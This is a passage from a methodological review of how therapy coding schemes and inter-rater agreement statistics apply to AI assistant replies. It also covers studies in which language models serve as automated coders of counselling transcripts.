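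Alliance scales measure the relationship between client and therapist, whatever technique the therapist uses. The best known, the Working Alliance Inventory, began as a questionnaire for clients and therapists, and researchers later adapted it for observers. The observer rates 36 statements from 1 to 7, with 12 each on the bond, agreement about goals, and agreement about tasks. The observer needs plenty of material from the client, such as objections, signs of trust, and comments on whether the work seems worthwhile, and a user who types one request and then leaves provides almost none.

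### Coding the email

The assistant's reply in the email example has four sentences. The codes below follow the published rules and examples as closely as possible, but another coder could reasonably code some sentences differently. MULTI raters don't code individual sentences, so the MULTI column gives the kind of item each sentence would support.

| Sentence | Verbal response modes | MITI | MULTI |
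|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting." | Reflection, in the form of an edification | Simple reflection | Understanding the client |
| "Does the panic come before meetings or after?" | Question | Question | Exploring the problem |
| "Slow breathing can help, so try in for four and out for six." | Edification, then advisement | Persuade | Teaching a skill |
| "Here is a draft of the email." | Edification | No code | No item |

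The assistant's sympathetic sentence is a borderline case in the MITI. Moyers and colleagues count "You sound exhausted" as a reflection, but do not code general support such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking." The assistant's sentence is closer to the first example, but it probably wouldn't raise the empathy rating much because it mostly expresses sympathy.

The schemes differ most in how they code the breathing advice. Under verbal response modes, coders split the sentence at "so", because each half can stand as a separate assertion, and code the second half as an advisement. Stiles gives "Take out the trash" the same code as a therapist's instruction to take five deep breaths. He also suggests a way to separate advice about what to do during the session from advice for life outside it, but the assistant's sentence could be either.

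A MITI coder would most likely code the advice as Persuade, because the user asked for help with an email, not with panic, and the assistant neither asked permission nor left the choice open. A coder who read the sentence as neutral information would choose Giving Information, which is also the default when the coder can't decide. A coder who read it as instructions for an exercise to do on the spot would give it no code. If the user had asked what to do about the panic, the code would be Persuade with Permission.

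A MULTI rater would probably treat the same advice as an ordinary technique. Baldo and colleagues use guided breathing as their example of building a skill, a category they trace to three MULTI items. One of those items also appears under their category for planning a next step, so the distinction between teaching a technique and recommending one is unclear here too.

The sentence that most resembles treatment is therefore neutral under verbal response modes, a fault under the MITI and a therapeutic technique under MULTI. These classifications are compatible because the schemes measure different things. Motivational interviewing discourages unrequested advice on the theory that it makes ambivalent people defend what they already do, while behavioural therapists routinely teach breathing exercises. A researcher who reported that an assistant had performed "a therapeutic act" would have to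 specify which scheme they used to classify it.

None of the schemes has a suitable category for the email itself, which may well be most of the reply. Under verbal response modes, a quoted text gets one code whatever its length, because its contents belong to a different relationship, here the one between the user and the manager. A 300-word draft and the sentence introducing it together count as one edification, the same code "It's nine o'clock" would get. MITI coders skip off-topic material, and MULTI has no item for writing things for the client. A therapist might draft an email with a client to practice being assertive, which a rater could count as work on a skill, but here the assistant simply wrote it.

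This gap is unsurprising because people design schemes around the conversations they study. Stiles observes that schemes for medical interviews tend to have several kinds of question, those for labour negotiations concentrate on agreement and disagreement, and one for young children has a category for remarks like "all gone". He advises researchers who need a new distinction to subdivide an existing mode instead of adding a ninth. Drafted text could become a subtype of edification, which would at least let coders report how much of a conversation it took up.

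The example is also far too short for the MITI's summary scores. One reflection and one question give a ratio of 1:1, which meets the threshold for fair practice. The percentage of complex reflections is 0% if the coder calls the only reflection simple and 100% if complex. For sessions of two to five minutes, Moyers and colleagues suggest doing only the behaviour counts.

### Features of assistant text that the manuals did not foresee

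The MITI counts each code only once per turn. Simple and complex reflections share one slot, as do the two kinds of persuasion, so a turn can receive at most eight codes. This rule makes little difference for a counsellor who speaks briefly, but it can change the result for an assistant, which may sympathise, ask three questions, explain what panic is and recommend four exercises before the user can respond.

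Suppose an assistant sends ten replies, each with a simple reflection, a complex reflection and three questions. Counted individually, these are 20 reflections and 30 questions, a ratio of 0.67:1, which is below the fair threshold. Half of the reflections are complex. Under the MITI's rule, however, each reply counts as one complex reflection and one question, so the ratio rises to 1:1, which meets the fair threshold, and the percentage of complex reflections rises to 100%. A counsellor who spread the same remarks over 50 short turns would get 0.67:1 and 50%.

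Lists make the difference between units even larger. If an assistant answers a question about panic with ten bulleted tips, a coder using verbal response modes would normally record ten advisements, one for each tip. A MITI coder would record one instance of persuasion with permission, because the user asked. A MULTI rater would treat the whole list as one reason to rate a few items higher. Stiles treats instructions that a speaker merely passes on, such as the steps for installing a modem, as one quoted statement, so a coder using verbal response modes would also have to decide whether the tips are the assistant's own advice or a list it is reciting.

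Typed conversations also lack tone of voice, which Moyers and colleagues tell coders to listen for when deciding whether a remark is a confrontation. One of their examples of Confront is "You have no concerns whatsoever about your drinking?", but on a screen the same words could be plain curiosity. This is less of a problem for verbal response modes, which coders can apply to most utterances from a transcript alone. In Hill's system, three of the 14 categories (silence, minimal encouragers, and remarks about the client's nonverbal behaviour) would be mostly or entirely empty. For example, an assistant that answers every message with a paragraph never just says "mm-hm".

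Finally, conversations with an assistant aren't divided into sessions. The MITI's 20-minute excerpt, the MULTI, the CTRS and the alliance scales all depend on a session with a start, an end and a length. An assistant can produce 20 minutes' worth of speech in a few seconds, and a user may return to the same thread three days later or start a new one about the same panic. Someone has to decide whether to rate the thread, the day or everything the user has ever written, and the scores will depend on that decision. A MULTI rater would call skill teaching highly characteristic of the conversation if the breathing advice came in a thread of its own, but barely characteristic if the user had asked for the email at the end of a long thread about spreadsheets.

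## How agreement between human coders is measured

Two careful coders might label the breathing advice in the email example differently, one as Persuade and the other as Giving Information. To measure how often this happens, researchers have two or more people code the same transcripts separately and then calculate an agreement coefficient. Different coefficients can give very different values for the same coding. Two coders can agree on 97% of turns and still disagree on most of the turns where at least one of them found the act being coded.

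### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two coders read 1,000 turns and decide whether each one contains an interpretation. Percentage agreement is the share of turns on which they make the same decision.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A does not | 15 | 950 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The two coders agreed on 970 of 1,000 turns, or 97%, but in 950 of those neither marked an interpretation. Of the 50 turns in which at least one coder marked an interpretation, both did in only 20.

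Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder marked as many turns as they actually did, but at random. Each coder marked 3.5% of turns, so by chance both would mark 0.1% of turns (0.035 × 0.035) and both would skip 93.1% (0.965 × 0.965). That makes Pₑ about 0.932, and kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

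Agreement of 97% would be much more impressive for a common act. If, out of 1,000 turns, both coders had marked a question in 485, each coder alone had marked one in another 15, and neither had marked one in the remaining 485, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.94.

When an act is rare, coders agree on almost every turn because they both mark almost nothing. A coder who never marked an interpretation would agree with coder A on 96.5% of turns, but kappa would be 0. Changing a few marks can also affect kappa greatly. If coder B had not marked five of the 20 shared interpretations, percentage agreement would have fallen only slightly, to 96.5%, but kappa would have dropped to 0.44.

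Some statisticians think kappa is too low for rare categories. The low figure seems fair as a measure of how well coders find therapeutic acts, though, since coder B also marked only 20 of the 35 interpretations that coder A marked. Double-coding more transcripts makes the estimate more precise. Choosing transcripts with many interpretations would probably raise kappa, but the result would no longer apply to ordinary conversations.

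### Turns with several labels

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between codes that different coders gave to the same turn. Dₑ is the average disagreement between codes drawn at random from the whole set. In the interpretation example, alpha is also about 0.56. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders and with missing data, and lets the researcher define how far apart two codes are.

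Jaccard distance is useful when a turn can have several labels, because coders may agree on only some of them. It is 1 minus the ratio of labels both coders used to labels either coder used. If one coder marks {question, reflection} and the other marks {reflection}, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. If the average distance is 0.2 between label sets for the same turn and 0.8 between randomly paired sets, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.8), or 0.75.

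When one coder misses a label, it lowers the agreement score by 0.5 on a two-label turn but by only 0.2 on a five-label turn. Coefficients for a therapist's short remarks are therefore not directly comparable with those for an assistant's long replies.

### Scores on a scale

For global ratings, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions:

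ICC = session variance ÷ (session variance + coder variance + leftover variance)

Coder variance arises because some coders are stricter than others. Suppose the variances are 0.6 for sessions, 0.1 for coders and 0.3 for residual error. The ICC for a single coder is 0.60. It rises to 0.67 (0.6 ÷ 0.9) if the researcher ignores differences in strictness and asks only whether coders rank sessions alike, and to 0.82 if the researcher instead averages three coders' scores, because their errors partly cancel out. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which version they used.

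The labels for good and bad values also differ. *Using a Single Measure To Assess Adherence and Differentiation in Family Therapy* cites two sets of guidelines. An ICC of 0.70 is "good" under one and "fair" under the other. When sessions are all about equally good, the ICC will be low even if coders' scores are close, because there is little real difference between sessions to detect.

### How well trained people agree

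Trained coders can agree well on the MITI. In 2016, Theresa Moyers and four colleagues had student raters code 50 recordings with its fourth version. Agreement was good to excellent on most scores, but weaker on emphasising autonomy and on the percentage of complex reflections. In *MITI 4.2.1 hindamissüsteemi rakendatavus ja hindajatevaheline kooskõla simuleeritud tingimustes* (Saunoris, 2025), four coders rated 14 interviews that Estonian medical students held with people trained to play patients. The ICCs were between 0.73 and 0.97 for most scales.

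Coders need a lot of training to reach this agreement. According to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, the manual for an earlier MITI version tells coders to expect more than 40 hours of initial training and probably weekly group practice. The Stockholm coders in *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* train for 120 hours and code together every week, but they still reached only fair agreement on two measures, including the count of acts that go against the method, such as confronting the client.

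Results for the CTRS are more mixed. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, expert raters had an ICC of 0.61 across 15 sessions, but agreed in 93% of cases on whether the therapist had reached the pass mark of 40. The 93% is hard to interpret without knowing how many passed. If 14 of the 15 did, a rater who passed everyone would also reach 93% agreement. *Leveraging routine clinical materials and mobile technology to assess CBT fidelity* reports higher ICCs, from 0.79 to 0.84, in its research team's earlier work with the CTRS and a related scale.

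Published agreement figures can also make a coding scheme look more reliable than it is, because researchers often keep only the coders who do well in training. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence*, a study of a different competence scale, an expert trained four senior psychology students for three days and had each rate ten practice sessions, after which only one scored well enough to rate the study's actual sessions.

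MULTI also requires long training for observers, according to *Development of a measure quantifying helpful psychotherapy interventions*. Its breadth makes agreement harder to estimate. A cognitive therapist may use almost none of the psychodynamic techniques on the list, so scores on those items barely vary in a sample of cognitive therapy. Their ICCs can then be low even if raters nearly always give the same score.

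Coders usually agree more on questions than on empathy. Questions are mostly recognisable from their grammar, and a session contains plenty of them. To rate empathy, a coder has to infer what the client meant, judge how well the therapist understood it, and reduce a whole session to one number. Saunoris found the highest agreement for questions and simple reflections, and lower agreement for empathy. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* dropped all five of the MITI's global ratings because of low agreement and kept only the counts. *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* reports that two raters' averaged scores had an ICC of 0.98 for reviewing homework but 0.79 for interpersonal effectiveness.

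Coders can disagree even when they are only counting acts. To count how often a counsellor challenges a client, they must judge whether each remark was a confrontation or a frank question, and skilled counsellors rarely confront anyone. That may be why the Stockholm coders reached only fair agreement on acts of this kind.

Coders can also agree on counts while disagreeing about particular remarks. Two coders may each find 20 reflections in a session but have only 12 in common. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity*, which draws on sessions from five trials, reports that agreement was generally higher for session totals than for individual utterances. Totals may be enough for giving a trainee feedback, but not for deciding whether a particular reply from an assistant was a therapeutic act.

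### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

All these coders rated human counsellors. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate replies from AI models. The team wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying the problem's severity and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, which gave 360 single replies.

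After a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, without knowing which model had written it. The team then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. In the published rubric, 5 is the best score on every dimension, including the two about harm.

| Dimension | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
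| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
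| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These results are poor. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67, and the highest here is 0.209. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different principles. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The clearest split was over boundaries, where C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4, C scored 163 2. C explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional.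 A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that it would require someone to give up a defensible clinical view and might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They also question whether a correct answer exists. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

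### Would training or a narrower rubric help?

The interviews are fairly strong evidence that carelessness does not explain the split over boundaries. The evidence that training could not have reduced the split is much weaker, because 90 minutes of training is a small fraction of the 40 hours that MITI coders need. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we also don't know how consistent each one's scores were.

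The rubric contributed to the disagreement. To earn a 4 for boundaries, a reply must both state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI meets only the second requirement. C seems to have scored one requirement and A the other. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the model's role and one about the referral, would probably have produced much better agreement.

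A constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the replies. The negative alpha for boundaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it. The replies may also have been too alike to produce high ICCs. Most of the average scores lie between 3.5 and 4.5, and the psychiatrists' scores deviated by only about half a point on average.

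The harm scores also raise a problem for the account of C as consistently strict. In the rubric Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so if C followed it, C's high scores mean that C considered the replies safer than the other coders did. Jafari and colleagues read those scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the replies.

A narrower rubric produced higher agreement in another study. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their alpha was 0.77, on a subject the three psychiatrists had disagreed about more than most.

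It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the rubric. The clinicians also trained together, received feedback between batches and worked for the same company, Spring Health, which employs the study's authors. They still disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, and in 27.5% of those disagreements one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

The form also classes a missing reminder of AI status as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, which settled in advance the issue that divided A and C. A clinician who shares C's view can apply that rule reliably and still think it is wrong. Training and narrower questions can therefore do much to improve agreement about what a reply contains, but they can't settle how much a missing disclaimer should matter. Agreement about content matters more for detecting therapeutic acts, so the psychiatrists' low coefficients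 are not a reason to give up on coding.

### Judging an automated coder against human labels

Researchers usually test an automated coder by comparing its labels with a human coder's. The result is only meaningful alongside a measure of how well human coders agree with each other on the same transcripts. A program that reaches a kappa of 0.55 with a human coder on interpretations is doing about as well as a second person if two people reach 0.56, but badly if they reach 0.90. The kappa has to be calculated for interpretations alone, because a program that never marked one could still agree with a person on 96.5% of turns.

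Errors in human scores limit how closely even a perfect program can agree with them. Suppose a single rater's CTRS scores have a reliability of 0.61 and the errors are random. If a program measured every therapist's true competence without error, its scores would correlate with the rater's at only √0.61, or about 0.78. Comparing the program with the average or majority view of several coders reduces this problem. The program can then agree with the group more closely than the coders agree with one another, as one did in the study by Bentley and colleagues.

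Averaging does not help when people disagree on principle. If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist had described it that way, and a program trained on such averages would learn a standard that nobody holds. Majority votes have a similar weakness. About a quarter of the majority labels in the study by Bentley and colleagues came from a two-to-one split, so a program marked wrong on one of those may have matched an experienced clinician's label.

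Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each dimension, asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, and keeping their ratings separate. Researchers could then report which coders a program agrees with, and have a human review the replies that coders disagree on. They would also need to measure human agreement separately on assistants' conversations, because coders who agree well on therapy sessions may agree less on these. Five psychologists agreed less when they coded sessions that a model had written.

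## Language models as coders of therapy talk

Assistants hold too many conversations for people to code by hand, so applying therapy coding schemes to them at scale requires an automated coder. One such scheme, the Experiencing Scale, is a seven-point rating of how deeply clients explore their own feelings. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026) reports that coders train for 20 hours or more to use the scale and then need about two hours to code a 50-minute session.

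The automated coders of the 2010s were classifiers, programs that learn from hand-coded sessions which words tend to go with which code. Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy*, tested one on motivational interviewing with participants from five trials. A later system, CORE-MI, learned from 356 hand-coded sessions and used features of the speaker's voice as well as the words, as David Atkins reported in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* (2017). Most automated work on treatment fidelity concerned motivational interviewing, according to Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*. Since therapists usually mix approaches, Mehta, Caperton and colleagues (2022), in *Psychotherapy is Not One Thing*, used MULTI to model several at once.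 (Baldo and colleagues also have a classifier for the ten categories they condensed from MULTI.)

A large language model can start from written instructions, whereas a classifier needs a new set of hand-coded sessions for every coding scheme. A research team without programmers can therefore try a language model in an afternoon. Latynov and Vlasova (2026), in *Automated systems for coding psychotherapeutic discourse*, conclude from a review of recent work that AI can now code therapy talk about as well as people can. The studies below support that conclusion for some codes but not others.

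### How a prompted model codes a conversation

Researchers begin by putting the coding manual, or a summary of it, into the prompt. Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a definition of each code, rules for telling similar codes apart, and instructions for remarks that fit none of them, such as greetings. The model had to return a true-or-false decision with a short reason, in a fixed format that another program checked for missing fields. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, found that simplifying a definition reduced noise more than elaborating it.

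With a long scale, the researcher also has to decide how many items to put in each prompt. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, using a 60-item scale for cognitive behavioural therapy. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.61 when it received all 60 items in one prompt and 0.72 when it received them in ten prompts of six. A larger model, Gemma4-26B, did slightly better with all 60 items together, so researchers have to test which arrangement works best for each model.

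The examples, which come next, are passages with the correct codes attached. Yim and colleagues tried zero to ten examples, and Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) tried up to 100 in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*. The choice and order of examples can affect a model's answers, so Ong and colleagues ran the model three times for each remark, with a new random selection each time.

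The prompt also has to contain enough of the surrounding conversation. A model that receives only the sentence with the breathing advice can't tell whether the user asked for it, and the MITI code depends on that. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah, Holt and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers with no, one and five previous utterances. Chen and colleagues gave their model a different amount of context for each quality they measured, with longer stretches for rapport than for a single empathic remark.

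The order in which a model gives its score and its reasons also affects performance. Pillai and colleagues had models either score an item and then justify the score, or extract the relevant passages and compare them with the item's definition before scoring it. With six items per prompt, Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.67 when it justified its scores afterwards and 0.72 when it extracted evidence first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasons written after a score cannot change that score.

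The same prompt can produce different codes on different runs, so many researchers run it several times and take the majority or the average. If three runs code the breathing advice as Persuade, Persuade and Giving Information, the majority code is Persuade. If each run had an independent 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no code, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. In practice, runs of the same model share its errors. A model that consistently mistakes advice for neutral information will do so in all three runs, and voting won't correct it. Ong and colleagues partly avoided this in a later step of their study by taking a majority vote among three different models.

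Finally, the researcher compares the model's codes with human codes for conversations that were not used to develop the prompt. Ong and colleagues drew all their examples from a pool of 200 remarks and kept the other 7,800 or so hand-coded remarks for testing. The result also depends on how the researchers settled disagreements between human raters. In that study, a remark counted as clinically relevant if either of two raters said so, so a model that matches these labels will mark more remarks than a typical rater would.

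### Agreement with human coders

Cardozo and colleagues studied a programme in which trained facilitators use motivational interviewing to talk to adolescents about alcohol and drugs. Two certified facilitators and GPT-4.1 coded all 72 facilitator messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions in which a chatbot played the adolescent. The kappas varied greatly from code to code.

| Code | Two human coders | GPT-4.1 and coder 1 | GPT-4.1 and coder 2 |
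|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmation | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open question | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed question | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflection | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflection | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a second human coder on the first three codes. It never marked a complex reflection, but it still agreed with the two coders on 94% and 96% of messages for that code because they had marked only four and three messages as complex reflections. A few messages are weak evidence about any model, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. But if an automated coder never marked complex reflections, every conversation it scored would have 0% complex reflections and fail the MITI threshold, however good the counsellor was.

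The coders also completed a 21-item checklist of the programme's required steps. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.67 with one human coder and 0.26 with the other, while the two people had a kappa of 0.53 with each other. A study using only one of these people would therefore have reported either good or poor agreement, depending on which one it used. In the second session, GPT-4.1 ticked 20 of the 21 items, while the people ticked 16 and 17, which suggests it may have ticked too many.

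Yim and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the Experiencing Scale, which covers the client's side of the conversation. They took 79 transcripts from the scale's manual, removed the therapist's words, and had ChatGPT rate the client's most common and highest levels. With five examples in the prompt, the ICCs between the ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini and those in the manual were 0.68 for the most common level (0.67 in the abstract) and 0.71 for the highest.

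The examples may have contributed little, since o3-mini had already scored 0.65 and 0.64 without any. The study's design also makes the examples look more useful than they were, because the team built up the set from transcripts that the model had rated badly, then left those transcripts out of the scoring. Removing difficult cases tends to raise agreement even if the model learns nothing from them. Scoring every version of the prompt on the same transcripts would have avoided this.

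Chen and colleagues used a much larger dataset, about 2,000 hours of professionally transcribed therapy. They had models rate the therapist's empathy, the rapport between therapist and client, and how much the client disclosed and felt. To validate the scores, 27 students with some training in psychology rated samples of the transcripts. The ICCs between model and students ranged from 0.60 for emotional reactions (expressions of warmth or concern) to 0.81 for rapport. The students agreed with one another to a similar degree, at 0.63 for emotional reactions and 0.72 for rapport.

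Those figures are respectable but somewhat generous. Chen and colleagues reported the ICC for averaged scores, which is higher than the ICC for a single rater. The ordinary correlation between the model's rapport scores and the students' was 0.68. The team also chose samples balanced across labels, whereas some labels are rare in ordinary sessions. The students were not clinicians, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the figures don't measure agreement with expert judgement.

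Karin Hammerfald and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on hand-coded examples to recognise microcounselling skills, basic techniques such as open questions, affirmations and reflective listening. The abstract of their talk at the Vitalis health conference, *How can AI be used to strengthen the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy?* (2025), gives a kappa of 0.65 and an accuracy of 74%. The model recognised common skills with distinctive wording well but struggled with subtler ones that depend on what is implicit between therapist and client.

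Pillai and colleagues used the hardest material, hour-long sessions with people who had schizophrenia or another illness with psychotic features. Two supervisors rated 30 sessions on the 60-item scale, and their agreement on the ten sessions they both rated was a kappa of 0.71. A therapist can pass an item by leaving something out for good reason, so the models had to judge whether omissions were justified as well as what the therapist did. The team's preferred combination of model and prompt reached a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors, and the best combination reached 0.50. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the team selected them from 45 combinations tested on the same 30 sessions.

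The team also ran a test that needed no human ratings. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some participants cognitive behavioural therapy and others only supportive contact. The automated scores were higher for the therapy group on all five of the specific skills, and significantly higher on four. So a coder that is too inaccurate to judge a single session can still detect a difference between groups of sessions.

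Across these studies, agreement is highest for acts that coders can recognise from the wording and lower for acts they have to infer. Human coders show a similar pattern. Most of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but larger or newer ones might not do much better. When Chen and colleagues gave identical prompts to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, overall ICCs ranged only from 0.71 to 0.80.

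### Stable scores and accurate scores

A high coefficient can also come from comparing a model's repeated scores with each other. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how far four models repeated their own scores and how far they matched experts. The models scored 18 Japanese counselling sessions about problems at work, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Each model scored every session three times. Fifteen counselling experts also rated the sessions without knowing how they were produced, and each session received eight to ten expert ratings.

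The models rated sessions on four MITI-style scales and one overall quality scale, all from 1 to 5. Run-to-run ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the scale. On cultivating change talk, all four models were highly repeatable, with ICCs of at least 0.85, but they were not equally accurate. Claude Opus 4.8's average was only 0.08 below the experts', while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the better sessions more than a point too high.

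A model's ratings can even be repeatable because it fails to distinguish between sessions. GPT-5.5 gave a 4 for empathy in all 36 of its ratings of the twelve sessions with structured instructions, so those ratings don't show which sessions were more empathic.

The overall quality scores show a more serious problem. GPT-4-turbo produced a third of the sessions with a minimal instruction and another third with a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. Claude 3 Opus produced the remaining third with the same structured prompt.

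| Average overall quality | GPT-4-turbo, minimal | GPT-4-turbo, structured | Claude 3 Opus, structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

All four models gave much higher scores than the experts did. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4-turbo's structured sessions to its minimal ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored the minimal ones about half a point higher. Subtracting a constant could correct scores that are uniformly too high, but not a reversed ranking. On partnership and empathy, all four models ranked the two groups of sessions as the experts did, which is a reason to have an automated coder rate specific qualities rather than quality in general.

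The experts are an imperfect standard too. They had no joint training for this study, and a single expert's ratings had an ICC of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. Averaging the experts' ratings raised the ICC to about 0.8, which is reliable enough to take the gap in overall quality seriously. For softening sustain talk, even the averaged ratings reached only 0.30, probably because the simulated clients hardly ever argued against changing. The models' high scores on that scale are therefore hard to interpret.

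Three runs of one model cannot replace three coders. To find out whether a consistent model is also accurate, researchers have to compare its coding with human coding of the same transcripts, and report the average difference and the ranking as well as a coefficient.

### Transcripts the model may already have read

A language model's training text may include published coding manuals. This is harmless in itself, since human coders also study the manual. It becomes a problem when the manual prints transcripts with their correct ratings and researchers test the model on those transcripts.

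Yim and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that their results may partly reflect familiarity with the manual. How much difference that familiarity made is unclear. Pillai and colleagues used private recordings and reported lower figures, but they also used smaller models, longer sessions and a different scale, so the comparison shows little about the effect of familiarity.

A researcher could test whether the model had already seen the manual's transcripts by comparing them with new ones. Trained raters would score unpublished sessions similar in length and difficulty to the manual's, and the same model would rate both sets with the same prompt. If the model agreed with the human ratings much more closely on the manual's transcripts, it had probably seen them before. Yim and colleagues say that a test on independent data is under way. Asking the model to continue a transcript from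 its opening lines is a quicker check, but a model can memorize a rating without being able to reproduce the text.

### Models that grade their own family

An automated coder and the assistant it scores may come from the same company or even be the same model. A coder that favours its own style would then overrate the assistant. The risk is greatest when developers build the whole test out of models, as in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026), where AI agents play the trainee and the patient and another agent scores the session. In that study, 16 people also rated sessions for each type of therapy, which partly guarded against this risk.

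The scores from Kiuchi and colleagues show no sign that models favour sessions from their own family, though the check is rough because the study did not set out to test this. The experts rated the structured sessions from GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus almost equally. On overall quality, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the Claude sessions 0.39 higher than the GPT sessions and Claude Fable 5 scored them 0.56 higher, but GPT-5.5 also scored them 0.55 higher. On empathy, both Claude models scored the GPT sessions very slightly higher.

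The evidence is weak, because each group has only six sessions and the models that wrote them were two years older than the ones that scored them. A model may more easily recognise text as similar to its own when a closer relative wrote it. A proper test would have models from several companies reply to the same messages, then have all of those models and a panel of people score every reply without being told which model wrote it. If a model favours its own family, its scores would exceed the people's by more for that family's replies than for other replies, and by more than other models' scores do for the same replies.

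### Length and warmth

Kiuchi and colleagues also read the models' written reasons for their scores. These often cited a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan as strengths. The experts, writing about the same sessions, complained that the counsellor was too directive and reflected emotions only superficially. Claude Opus 4.8's reasons were the closest to the experts' concerns. A model's written reasons do not prove what produced its score, but the high overall ratings are consistent with the praise.

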